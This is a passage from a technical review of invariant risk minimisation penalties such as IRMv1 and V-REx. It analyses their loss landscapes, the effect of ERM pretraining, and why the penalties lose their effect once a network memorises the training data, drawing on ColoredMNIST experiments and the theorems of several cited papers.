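| 500 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.305 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
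| 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

The best predictor changes gradually as $\lambda$ increases, with no abrupt change at $\lambda=87$. At about $\lambda=40$, the weight on shape exceeds the weight on colour and test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%, although the predictor still uses colour. For large $\lambda$, the remaining colour weight is about $105/\lambda$, or 0.001 at the $\lambda=100{,}000$ used for ColoredMNIST.

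The main obstacle on this route is slow progress. Near the stable solution, the penalty curves about 220 times more sharply across the valley than along it. Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it needs several hundred of them to make much progress in the flat one. Progress is even slower when the environments are more similar. Halving the difference between colour's two correlations makes the valley floor about four times flatter. A second stage that stops too soon can therefore leave weight on colour, even though the penalty would keep falling with more training.

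V-REx has a simpler landscape. In the same model its penalty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1,R_2)=0.01\,b^2\left(1-\tfrac a2\right)^2.$$

Raising the shape weight and lowering the colour weight both reduce this variance, so the straight line from the ERM solution is downhill all the way. Once the colour weight reaches zero, the risk term alone brings the shape weight to 0.5. The stable solution has a lower V-REx objective than the ERM solution when the V-REx weight $\beta$ exceeds about 120.

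### Plotted landscapes

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, plotted the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling for a two-bit problem. All three penalties are low when the network's output is near zero, which they say is why training from random weights works so poorly. After ERM, the outcome depends on whether a good path leads from the ERM solution to the stable one. They describe long, narrow ravines in the penalty landscape and paths that often climb, and conclude that the effect of the number of ERM epochs is essentially unpredictable.

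In their two-bit problem, shape matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. These rates differ from those in the original ColoredMNIST, and they give the IRMv1 penalty an additional zero at $(0.625,\,0.331)$, where the predictor uses colour. The ERM solution, $(0.665,\,0.281)$, is close to this zero and much further from the stable solution, $(0.8,\,0)$.

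Here, the penalty forms a barrier between the network and the stable solution. Even along the lowest path, it nearly triples before it starts to fall. In the other direction, it falls directly to zero at a solution that uses colour. The original ColoredMNIST numbers create no such barrier, so the plot is poor evidence that one exists there.

The V-REx variance falls along the straight line in this problem too. Spectral decoupling does not compare environments, and its penalty is smallest when the network outputs zero, so minimizing it need not stop at the stable solution.

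Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the penalties can keep a network from learning to use a spurious feature. They first trained a network on ColoredMNIST images without colour, so that it used only shape. They then trained it on the coloured images with six methods, each at the largest penalty weight in its search range. Test accuracy gradually fell as the networks began to use colour. They suggest that the penalties may have spurious solutions or may be too weak.

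The two-bit model does not predict this drift for IRMv1. With the original numbers, the penalty is never zero for a predictor that uses colour, and $\lambda=100{,}000$ would limit the colour weight to about 0.001. The drift may therefore come from something the model omits, such as a finite training set that the network can partly memorise.

### Theorems on heavy penalties and ERM pretraining

Chen and colleagues studied the same two stages in their two-layer convolutional network, using the logistic loss. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns IRMv1 without any ERM pretraining. It assumes small initial weights, little noise, a sufficiently wide network and a heavy penalty:

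$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sigma_0\,|\mathcal E|^{3/2}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the size of the initial weights and $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of training environments. With high probability, training then drives the derivative inside the penalty close to zero in every environment, while the stable and spurious components of the filters both remain negligible. The network satisfies the penalty by learning neither feature.

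The proof compares how fast the derivatives shrink with how fast the filters move. The derivatives shrink exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, so with a heavy penalty they are almost zero before the filters have moved much. The result holds for smooth nonlinear activations and any number of environments. It corresponds to the trap at zero in the two-bit model.

Proposition 4.3 considers a network with a linear activation, pretrained with ERM until its stable and spurious components have both stopped changing. If the sample is large enough, then with high probability the derivatives in the two environments sum to zero, and the next IRMv1 step increases the stable component and decreases the spurious one.

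This agrees with the two-bit calculation. With logistic loss too, the penalty's gradient at the end of ERM raises the shape weight and lowers the colour weight.

The proposition is narrower than its main statement suggests. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues prove it only for the ColoredMNIST error rates. The proof also covers only a single step, so it does not show that the network reaches the stable solution. The single-step limit is less serious in the two-bit model, where the valley continues downhill.

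### When ERM has barely learned the stable feature

When a network's spurious component has grown to a fixed size while its stable component is still close to zero, the next IRMv1 step shrinks the stable component (Corollary 4.4). Chen and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 needs features that ERM has already learned well.

The result is different in the two-bit model when the predictor uses only colour and has fitted it fully. With a shape weight of $a=0$ and a colour weight of $b=0.7$, gradient descent on the penalty raises the shape weight and lowers the colour weight. The risk also pushes the shape weight up, so descent on the full objective does the same.

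The two results differ because of an assumption about the colour weight. The proof of Proposition 4.3 inserts the values that the weights reach at the end of ERM. The proof of the corollary inserts the same error rates but never gives the colour weight a value, requiring only that its size be constant. The sign of the next step depends on that value. For $a=0$, the two-bit calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\left(g_1^2+g_2^2\right)=2b\left(1.4\,b^2-2b+0.7\right).$$

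This is negative when $b$ lies between about 0.61 and 0.82, so descent raises the shape weight in that range. The best colour-only predictor, with $b=0.7$, falls inside it. At a colour weight of 0.5, which is outside the range, the penalty pushes the shape weight below zero.

The logistic loss gives the same kind of exception. With no weight on shape, ERM would bring the colour weight to 1.73. In the large-sample limit of Chen and colleagues' update rule, the penalty lowers the shape weight while the colour weight is below about 1.56 and raises it above that value. The corollary therefore holds if ERM stops before the colour weight has nearly converged and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the risk. At a colour weight of 1, for example, $\lambda$ must exceed about 8.

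The first step does not determine where training ends, either. The table below shows where training ends in the two-bit model with a heavy IRMv1 penalty and small steps. Time $t$ is measured as in gradient flow on the ERM risk.

| State when the penalty begins | $a$ | $b$ | First change in $a$ | First change in $b$ | End of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM stopped at $t=0.2$ | 0.09 | 0.12 | Down | Down | Zero |
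| ERM stopped at $t=1$ | 0.26 | 0.40 | Up | Up | Stable solution |
| ERM converged | 0.29 | 0.60 | Up | Down | Stable solution |
| Colour only, partly fitted | 0 | 0.50 | Down | Up | Stable solution |
| Colour only, fully fitted | 0 | 0.70 | Up | Down | Stable solution |

When ERM stops very early, both weights are still so small that the penalty shrinks them back to zero. By $t=1$ they are large enough for the penalty to push them outwards to the valley, and descent then follows the valley floor to the stable solution. The corollary describes the starting point of the partly fitted colour-only predictor. Its shape weight falls to about $-0.06$, then rises once the colour weight has grown enough to reach the valley.

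The two-bit model needs some ERM pretraining, but that pretraining does not have to put weight on shape. Both this model and Chen and colleagues' data provide shape as a ready-made feature, so neither calculation tests whether IRMv1 can learn to detect shape from pixels.

V-REx avoids the initial decline in the two-bit model. The variance it penalises falls as the shape weight grows, as long as the colour weight is nonzero and $a$ is below 2.

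### Zero penalty with a predictor that uses colour

Some failures lie in the objective itself, and no choice of pretraining length removes them. The additional zero in Zhang and colleagues' landscape is an example. For a general correlation $c$ between shape and label, the derivative is

$$g_e=a^2+b^2-ac-s_e\,b(1-2ac).$$

The environments disagree only through the last term. Setting $b=0$ removes it, but so does setting $a=1/(2c)$. The remaining terms then cancel if

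$$b^2=\frac12-\frac1{4c^2},$$

which has a nonzero solution when $c^2>\tfrac12$. In other words, the penalty has a zero that uses colour whenever shape matches the label more than about 85.4% of the time. On the original ColoredMNIST $c^2$ is only 0.25, so the problem does not arise.

The cancellation is possible because greater colour reliability has two opposing effects. When colour matches the label more often, so does the output, which favours a larger output. But colour and shape also agree more often, which raises the average squared output and favours a smaller one. These effects balance exactly at $a=1/(2c)$. The penalty measures only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, so it does not capture the change in colour's relation to the label. The original IRM constraint, with an unrestricted final layer, would rule this predictor out.

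Kamath and colleagues proved that adding more environments of the same kind does not help, because $g_e$ is a straight-line function of colour's error rate. If it is zero at two different error rates, it is zero at all of them. Two environments with different error rates therefore determine every zero of the penalty, and adding more does not remove any.

Adding environments can still change which zero of the penalty has the lowest risk. When shape is right 90% of the time, the predictor that uses colour has the lowest risk if colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%, and the stable predictor does if it is between 29% and 71%. The average is 22.5% in Kamath and colleagues' altered ColoredMNIST, so the optimum moves smoothly from the ERM solution towards the predictor that uses colour as $\lambda$ grows. They had to compute this path by listing the stationary points of the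 objective, because standard optimisers sometimes stopped at local minima.

The starting point can still affect a particular run. The stable predictor also has zero penalty, and with a very large $\lambda$ a run that began there could stay nearby. But the ERM solution, $(0.692,\,0.246)$, is close to the zero-penalty predictor that uses colour, and the valley floor slopes down towards that predictor. A longer second stage or a heavier penalty would only bring the network closer to it.

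Neural networks showed a milder version of this failure. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the altered ColoredMNIST with squared loss and random hyperparameters, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on test loss, although the exact calculation predicts it would do worse. The gap between the methods became clearer when the network processed the greyscale digit and the overall colour separately, which brings it closer to the two-bit model.

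The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risks across environments, is positive at this additional zero of the IRMv1 penalty, because the risks in the two environments of the altered ColoredMNIST are 0.151 and 0.167 there. It can also be zero with a nonzero colour weight, at $a=1/c$, but the risk at that point is always higher than the stable predictor's.

### Sampling error and more than one stable predictor

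A heavier penalty is also more sensitive to small errors in the data. Kamath and colleagues compared three environments in which shape predicts the wrong label exactly 25% of the time with three slightly perturbed ones, in which the rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. Finite samples can easily produce such differences. In the perturbed data, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint exactly.

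IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and perturbed data when $\lambda$ was small. As $\lambda$ increased, its optimum on the perturbed data jumped to zero output. In the two-bit calculation, this happens at a $\lambda$ of roughly 10,000, because the weighted penalty remaining near the stable predictor then exceeds the predictor's reduction in risk compared with zero output. ERM pretraining may help in this case, because a local minimum remains near the stable predictor, and a network that arrives through the valley could settle there without reaching the global optimum.

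Exact IRM can also fail, even with unlimited data and a correct set of constraints. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem with two inputs, each of which has the same average relation to the label in every environment. No predictor that uses both inputs satisfies the constraint, so IRM can use only one. The first gives a squared-loss risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the second gives $0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between environments. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second input, which gives a higher risk than the first in any test environment where $\theta_e$ is positive.

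### Too few environments

ColoredMNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. Photographs may contain many spurious features, and combinations of them can appear stable even when each one changes.

Suppose two spurious features have average values of 2 and 1 for the positive class in one environment, and 1 and 2 in the other. The signs reverse for the negative class. If each feature also has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the sum of the two features has mean 3 for the positive class and variance 2 in both environments. A classifier based on this sum has the same optimal weight and the same risk in both, so neither IRMv1 nor V-REx penalises it.

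The sum may also be a better predictor in training than the stable feature. If the stable feature has mean 1 and variance 1 for the positive class, the best classifier based on it misclassifies 16% of examples, compared with 1.7% for the sum. If the spurious relations reverse at test, the classifier based on the sum misclassifies 98.3% of examples. A third training environment with means of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would have a mean of only 2 there.

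Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the general case. Their model draws a label $y=\pm1$ and then generates Gaussian features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features $z_e$ can change. The learner sees a function of both that loses no information and has unlimited data from each environment.

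Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. Theorem 3.1 assumes that the observed data are a linear function of the features and that the learner uses a linear representation. Under these assumptions, the IRM solution is the best predictor that uses only stable features if $E>d_e$, but it uses spurious features if $E\le d_e$.

The threshold comes from counting equations. A weighted combination of spurious features, with weight vector $p$, has the same relation to the label in all training environments if $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ has the same value in each. This gives one linear equation for each of the $E$ environments and one unknown for each of the $d_e$ spurious dimensions, so a suitable $p$ generally exists when $E\le d_e$. By Theorem 3.2, a predictor that uses only spurious features can then have a lower training risk than the best stable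 predictor.

Here, unlike in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem, more environments can help, because each one rules out some combinations. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments. They extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the risk. ERM pretraining doesn't change the result, because the theorem describes the objective's solution regardless of how training reaches it.

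Their Theorem 3.3 allows the data to be a nonlinear function of the features. It proves that some predictor can be nearly optimal under the penalised objective and almost identical to the best stable predictor on the training data. Yet this predictor gives the same answer as ERM on almost all inputs from an environment whose spurious means are far enough from those in training. If the spurious relations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero.

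Such a predictor is possible because high-dimensional Gaussian data lie mostly in thin regions around their means. A flexible network can use the stable features inside the regions the training environments occupy and the spurious features outside them. Kamath and colleagues point out that this requires environments that barely overlap. The theorem also proves only that the predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Still, its existence means that a low penalty on the training environments is weak evidence that a flexible network has stopped using the spurious features.

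## Why the penalty loses its effect when the training data are fitted perfectly

The two-bit model cannot fit ColoredMNIST perfectly. It uses only shape and colour, and on some images both indicate the wrong label, so its risk stays well above zero. A large network can also memorise individual images, and once it fits the training data perfectly, both penalties fall to nearly zero.

### From zero loss to zero penalty

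Suppose the two-bit model has a memory that adds $y-ax_1-bx_2$ to the output on each training image and nothing on a new image. The output then equals the label on every training image, for any weights $a$ and $b$. The IRMv1 derivative is the average of $(f-y)f$, which is zero in both environments. Both risks are also zero, so the V-REx variance is zero. On new images the output is still $ax_1+bx_2$. With the ERM weights, this output follows colour and is right 10% of the time at test, but neither penalty changes when $a$ or $b$ does.

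Real networks only come close to zero loss, but the penalties shrink as the loss does. If every environment's risk lies between 0 and $\delta$, the V-REx variance is at most $\delta^2/4$. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a similar bound for IRMv1, assuming that the derivative $g_e$ inside the penalty changes by at most $L$ per unit of the scale $w$.

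1. Changing $w$ by $-g_e/L$ lowers the risk by at least $g_e^2/(2L)$.
2. The risk cannot fall below zero, so this reduction is no larger than $R_e$.
3. If the risks sum to at most $\delta$, it follows that $g_e^2\le 2L\delta$.

The argument holds for any features. With logistic loss the penalty falls much faster than the bound requires. An example with margin $m=yf$ has loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the derivative. If every example has the same margin, the values are:

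| Margin | Loss | Derivative | Squared derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

A larger $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. At a margin of 10, $\lambda=100{,}000$ raises the penalty to 0.02 in each environment, far above the loss. But the derivative shrinks as the margin grows beyond about 1.28, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by fitting the training examples even more confidently, without reducing the weight on colour.

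*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that the original IRM constraint has the same weakness. If a final layer has zero loss in every environment, no other final layer can do better in any of them, so the constraint holds. Any network with zero training loss therefore solves both IRM and IRMv1, for every $\lambda$. This failure comes from having a finite training set, unlike the extra zero of the IRMv1 penalty in Kamath and colleagues' altered ColoredMNIST, which came from IRMv1's approximation of IRM.

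### The penalty during a long ERM run

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* measured the V-REx penalty during ERM training on ColoredMNIST, without applying it, along with the share of test predictions vulnerable to a change of colour. The networks had three layers and varied in width, and they were trained on 10,000 or 20,000 images. Both quantities rose quickly as the networks learned to use colour. The share of vulnerable predictions then fell somewhat and levelled off at 60% to 70%. The penalty fell to zero as the networks memorised the images, and it did so sooner in wider networks and with fewer images.

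ERM pretraining can therefore be too long as well as too short. After a very long run, a large network still uses colour, but the penalty no longer reflects this. The original ColoredMNIST experiment probably avoided this problem, since even a full run of ERM fitted few images beyond those whose labels colour predicts correctly.

Applying the penalty earlier does not guarantee that it will work. In other runs, the training objective included the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and a third IRM method. These penalties fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of test predictions were still vulnerable to colour.

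### A theorem about interpolating classifiers

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that interpolation can rule out invariance for every learning rule, even in linear classification. In their model the label is $y=\pm1$ with equal probability, and an input in environment $e$ has the distribution

$$\mathbf x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\boldsymbol\mu_c+y\,\theta_e\boldsymbol\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

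The stable direction $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ are perpendicular vectors in $d$ dimensions, with lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. Only $\theta_e$, the strength and sign of the spurious relation, differs between environments. The learner receives $N$ examples, $N_1$ from one environment and $N_2$ from another, each marked with its environment. It returns a linear classifier $\mathbf w$, whose robust error is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1.

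The theorem requires slightly more than correct answers on the training set. A classifier separates the data with normalised margin $\gamma>0$ if every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y_i\langle\mathbf w,\mathbf x_i\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}>\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2d}.$$

Theorem 1 takes any sample sizes above 65, any margin $\gamma\le1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error $\epsilon>0$. It sets $\theta_1=1$ and allows any $\theta_2>-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. There are then values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d>N$ for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

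- A particular two-phase algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
- The simple average of $y_i\mathbf x_i$ separates the training data with normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- If the directions of $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has robust error at least $1/2$.

Some invariant classifiers interpolate the training data in this setting, including the vector $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ if $\epsilon$ is small enough. But the data do not contain enough information to distinguish $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ from the many other classifiers that also fit them.

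The proof measures how far $\mathbf w$ overlaps with each direction. Let $A_c$ be its inner product with $\boldsymbol\mu_c$, and $A_s$ its inner product with $\boldsymbol\mu_s$. The error rate in an environment is then

$$Q\!\left(\frac{A_c+\theta A_s}{\sigma\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. If $\mathbf w$ overlaps with the spurious direction at least as much as with the stable one, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta=-1$, and the error is at least $1/2$. It remains to show that interpolation forces this overlap.

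The training data span at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions. Any part of $\mathbf w$ outside that span has almost no overlap with either random direction, so only combinations $\mathbf w=\sum_i\beta_iy_i\mathbf x_i$ matter. Take $\theta_2=0$ and scale everything so that $\mathbf w$ and the examples have length of about 1. In high dimensions the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, so an example gets most of its margin from its own coefficient $\beta_i$. Separating the first environment's examples therefore takes a total coefficient $B_1$ of at least roughly $N_1\gamma$, while the second environment's total $B_2$ is at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Ignoring constants,

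$$\frac{A_s}{A_c}\approx\frac{r_s^2B_1}{r_c^2(B_1+B_2)}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)}.$$

The ratio exceeds 1 when the spurious signal is strong enough. This means a classifier that fits the noise in each example from the first environment also picks up the spurious component of those examples.

How strong the spurious signal must be depends on the sample. If the second environment is small enough, the two signals can be similarly strong. With balanced data or a very small margin, the spurious signal has to be much stronger. The theorem shows that no interpolating rule is safe in every setting, but it does not show that every interpolating classifier fails. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but leave the proof to later work.

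The theorem also concerns only the classifier at the end of training, so it does not show that ERM pretraining causes the failure. It also applies to a model trained with a penalty from the first step if that model ends up interpolating the training data, but not to a pretrained model that stops fitting some training examples during the second stage.

### Tests in growing dimensions

The theorem applies to a penalty only if training with that penalty ends in interpolation. Wald and colleagues checked this by training linear models of increasing dimension on 800 examples from an environment with $\theta_1=1$ and 100 from one with $\theta_2=0$. The spurious direction was twice as long as the stable one. They used five methods: IRMv1, V-REx, MMD and CORAL (which both match distributions across environments), and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment.

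In low dimensions, these methods had much better robust accuracy than ERM. Above about 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank as the dimension increased further, with IRMv1 becoming almost indistinguishable from ERM.

A result in the appendix helps to explain this convergence. It applies to IRMv1 with logistic loss and weight decay, on data that a linear classifier can separate. As the weight decay tends to zero, any limiting direction of the minimiser is a maximum-margin classifier, the kind that ERM also favours. The result is about minimisers rather than gradient descent, but in the simulation IRMv1 without weight decay also came very close to the maximum-margin solution. MMD and CORAL did not maximise the margin, but they still separated the data and had poor robust accuracy.

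The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. A fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 turned each of the 4,795 training images into 512 numbers, and a random layer converted these into 50 to 2,500 features. Logistic regression then learned to recognise water birds from these features. The MinDiff penalty penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the two backgrounds, which should bring their false-negative rates closer together.

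The penalty narrowed the gap in false-negative rates until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features. Beyond that point, the penalty had no useful effect. This test used neither IRMv1 nor V-REx, which suggests that the problem is not specific to their formulas.

### Fitting first and imposing invariance afterwards

The two-phase algorithm in the theorem avoids the problem even though its first phase interpolates. It splits each environment's data in half. The first phase averages $y\mathbf x$ over one half of each environment, which gives two classifiers, $\mathbf w_1$ and $\mathbf w_2$. The second phase uses the held-out halves to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, in the combined predictor

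$$f(\mathbf x)=v_1\langle\mathbf w_1,\mathbf x\rangle+v_2\langle\mathbf w_2,\mathbf x\rangle.$$

It maximises the agreement between $f$ and the labels under two constraints. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ must be 1, and the average output on positive examples must be the same in both environments.

Apart from noise, $\mathbf w_e$ equals $\boldsymbol\mu_c+\theta_e\boldsymbol\mu_s$. The average output on positive examples in environment $e$ is therefore about

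$$(v_1+v_2)\,r_c^2+\theta_e\,(v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2)\,r_s^2.$$

The averages are equal in both environments only if $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$, which cancels the spurious direction. For example, if $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the algorithm subtracts half of the first classifier from the second, which leaves the stable direction at half its original strength.

The second phase fits only two parameters, so it cannot memorise the held-out examples. It uses held-out data because memorised noise contributes heavily to the outputs on the examples that produced $\mathbf w_1$ and $\mathbf w_2$, which would distort the comparison between environments. Wald and colleagues prove that if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1, the algorithm's robust error falls below any chosen target, given enough examples and sufficiently strong signals.

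In the simulation, a version with the V-REx penalty in the second phase learned robust predictors as the dimension grew and did not interpolate. On Waterbirds, adding the MinDiff penalty to the second phase reduced the gap in false-negative rates by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. The Waterbirds experiment used the whole training set in both phases, so it did not test the value of held-out data.

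The second stage can therefore still succeed after a first stage that interpolates the training data, but this first stage differs from ordinary ERM pretraining. It keeps a separate classifier for each environment, and the difference between these classifiers identifies the spurious direction. Averaging all 900 examples in the simulation would give a single classifier close to $\boldsymbol\mu_c+0.89\,\boldsymbol\mu_s$, and rescaling it could not change the ratio of the two components. A pretrained network gives the second stage many features to recombine, so whether that stage succeeds depends on what those features contain.

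### Averaging over final layers

Other responses keep a single network and change the penalty or the network's capacity. The method proposed in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the single final layer with a probability distribution over final layers. It estimates one distribution $q$ from the pooled data and one distribution $q_e$ from each environment, and penalises the difference in how well they explain that environment's data $D_e$:

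$$\sum_e\Big(\mathbb E_{w\sim q_e}[\ln p(D_e\mid w)]-\mathbb E_{w\sim q}[\ln p(D_e\mid w)]\Big).$$

If the representation contains only stable features, $q_e$ and $q$ become the same as the sample grows, and the penalty disappears. The method averages over final layers because one may fit every example by chance while other plausible ones still have losses that differ between environments. To save time, it computes each $q_e$ with one gradient step from the centre of $q$. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small ColoredMNIST network and 1.1 times as long for a ResNet-18.

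The advantage was largest when data were scarce. These are the test accuracies on ColoredMNIST, in per cent:

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | ERM without colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

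Ordinary regularisation was not an adequate substitute. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95.2% training accuracy but 21.8% test accuracy. The usual amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to 35.6%, and ten times that amount raised it to 49.8%. Another tenfold increase reduced both training and test accuracy to chance. With early stopping, the best test accuracy was still only 50.7%.

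The benefit is much less clear on photographs. Yoshida and Slavakis compared the methods on PACS, whose environments are different visual styles, and VLCS, whose environments are different photograph collections. ERM reached 76.7% on PACS and 57.7% on VLCS, while Bayesian IRM reached 76.3% and 56.7%. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) likewise concluded that no approximation of IRM yet generally beats well-tuned ERM.

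### Limiting the number of active weights

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly by restricting its capacity. They first analysed linear regression with stable features, spurious features and pure noise. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them can bring the IRMv1 objective to zero. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model can do so without using any stable feature. More environments do not help unless they add so many examples that the features no longer outnumber them.

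Their method, sparse IRM, learns which weights in the representation to keep active and limits the number throughout training. They compared it with dense training followed by pruning, in networks with 64, 160 or 640 units per hidden layer. These are test accuracies in per cent on ColoredMNIST with 50,000 training images:

| Method | Width 64 | Width 160 | Width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
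| Sparse ERM, no penalty | 15.0 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 60.2 |
| IRMv1 with pruning after dense training | 62.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty | 63.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| ERM without colour cue | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.5 |

Sparsity alone barely improved on ERM, so the gain comes from combining it with the penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested whether each representation still contained colour by training a small network to predict colour from it, using images in which colour and label were unrelated. The network was right 89% of the time with IRMv1, 83% with later pruning and 50% (chance) with sparse IRM.

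The timing of the restriction mattered more in a ResNet-18 trained on objects against coloured backgrounds. IRMv1 reached 72.5%, sparse IRM 87.4%, and pruning after dense training only 58.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that dense training can fill the network with spurious and noise features, and that pruning then permanently removes the stable ones. This does not always happen, since pruning after dense training helped the widest network in their ColoredMNIST experiments.

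They also offered a proof that sparse IRM finds the stable features in the linear model. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof does not distinguish sample averages from population averages. In their corrected analysis, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of stable features but only logarithmically with the total number of features. The guarantee assumes a search over all feature subsets of the right size, so Du and Banerjee also developed a faster method that makes only the final layer sparse.

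### Extrapolating the penalty

IRMv1 averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's derivative before averaging:

$$J_e=\mathbb E_e\!\left[\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x),y)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. $J_e$ is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. It is also linear in the data distribution, which makes it possible to extrapolate to mixtures of environments with negative proportions. One version of their method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst such mixture. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance.

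With squared loss, every example's derivative is zero at an exact fit, so neither version removes the basic problem. When labels are noisy, the new penalty can also favor a predictor that always outputs zero. In the two-bit model, $J_e$ is zero for that predictor and 0.19 for the stable-only predictor, so with v-IRMv1 the zero predictor has the lower objective for any $\lambda$ above about 0.7. Yoshida and Slavakis used $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000$ on ColoredMNIST, so the two-bit model does not explain their results.

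Those results show modest gains, again in test accuracy on ColoredMNIST:

| Network | Parameters | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.3 million | 65.7 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |

During the last 50 epochs, the ordinary IRMv1 penalty was close to zero in the IRMv1 runs. It stayed higher in the runs with the new penalties, which had better test accuracy. On PACS, v-IRMv1 reached 75.9% accuracy, slightly below ERM.

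The largest improvement came in a synthetic regression problem with two similar environments, where mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the stable weights by 72% compared with IRMv1. That model had ten parameters and 2,000 noisy examples, so it could not fit the training data perfectly. The result therefore supports using mm-IRMv1 when environments are too similar, but it is not evidence that the method helps with memorisation.

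IRMv1 itself lost only one percentage point when the network became about 40 times larger, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether the penalty fails. However, Yoshida and Slavakis selected their ColoredMNIST models using data from the test environment, which may have favoured runs that had memorised less.

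## Experiments that vary the starting point of invariance training

Because lock-in is a claim about training history, testing it requires runs that start from different points but use the same data, penalty and second stage. If the runs end up relying equally on colour, the starting point did not matter. Few experiments on invariance penalties have this design, because most use ERM pretraining in every run or in none.

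### Pretraining length on ColoredMNIST

Zhang and colleagues compared six lengths of ERM pretraining on the original ColoredMNIST: 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 epochs. For nearly all their methods, an epoch is one full-batch step, so the range includes the 190 steps used in the original code. They then trained the network with one of nine methods.

Six of these methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, compare environments. Of the other four, Fish, IGA and Fishr compare gradients across environments, and CLOvE penalises confidence that does not match accuracy. The remaining three methods (spectral decoupling, RSC and LfF) instead try to reduce reliance on easily learned features. For each method and pretraining length, Zhang and colleagues tried five penalty weights, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 for IRMv1 and V-REx, and kept the weight and stopping point with the best test accuracy.

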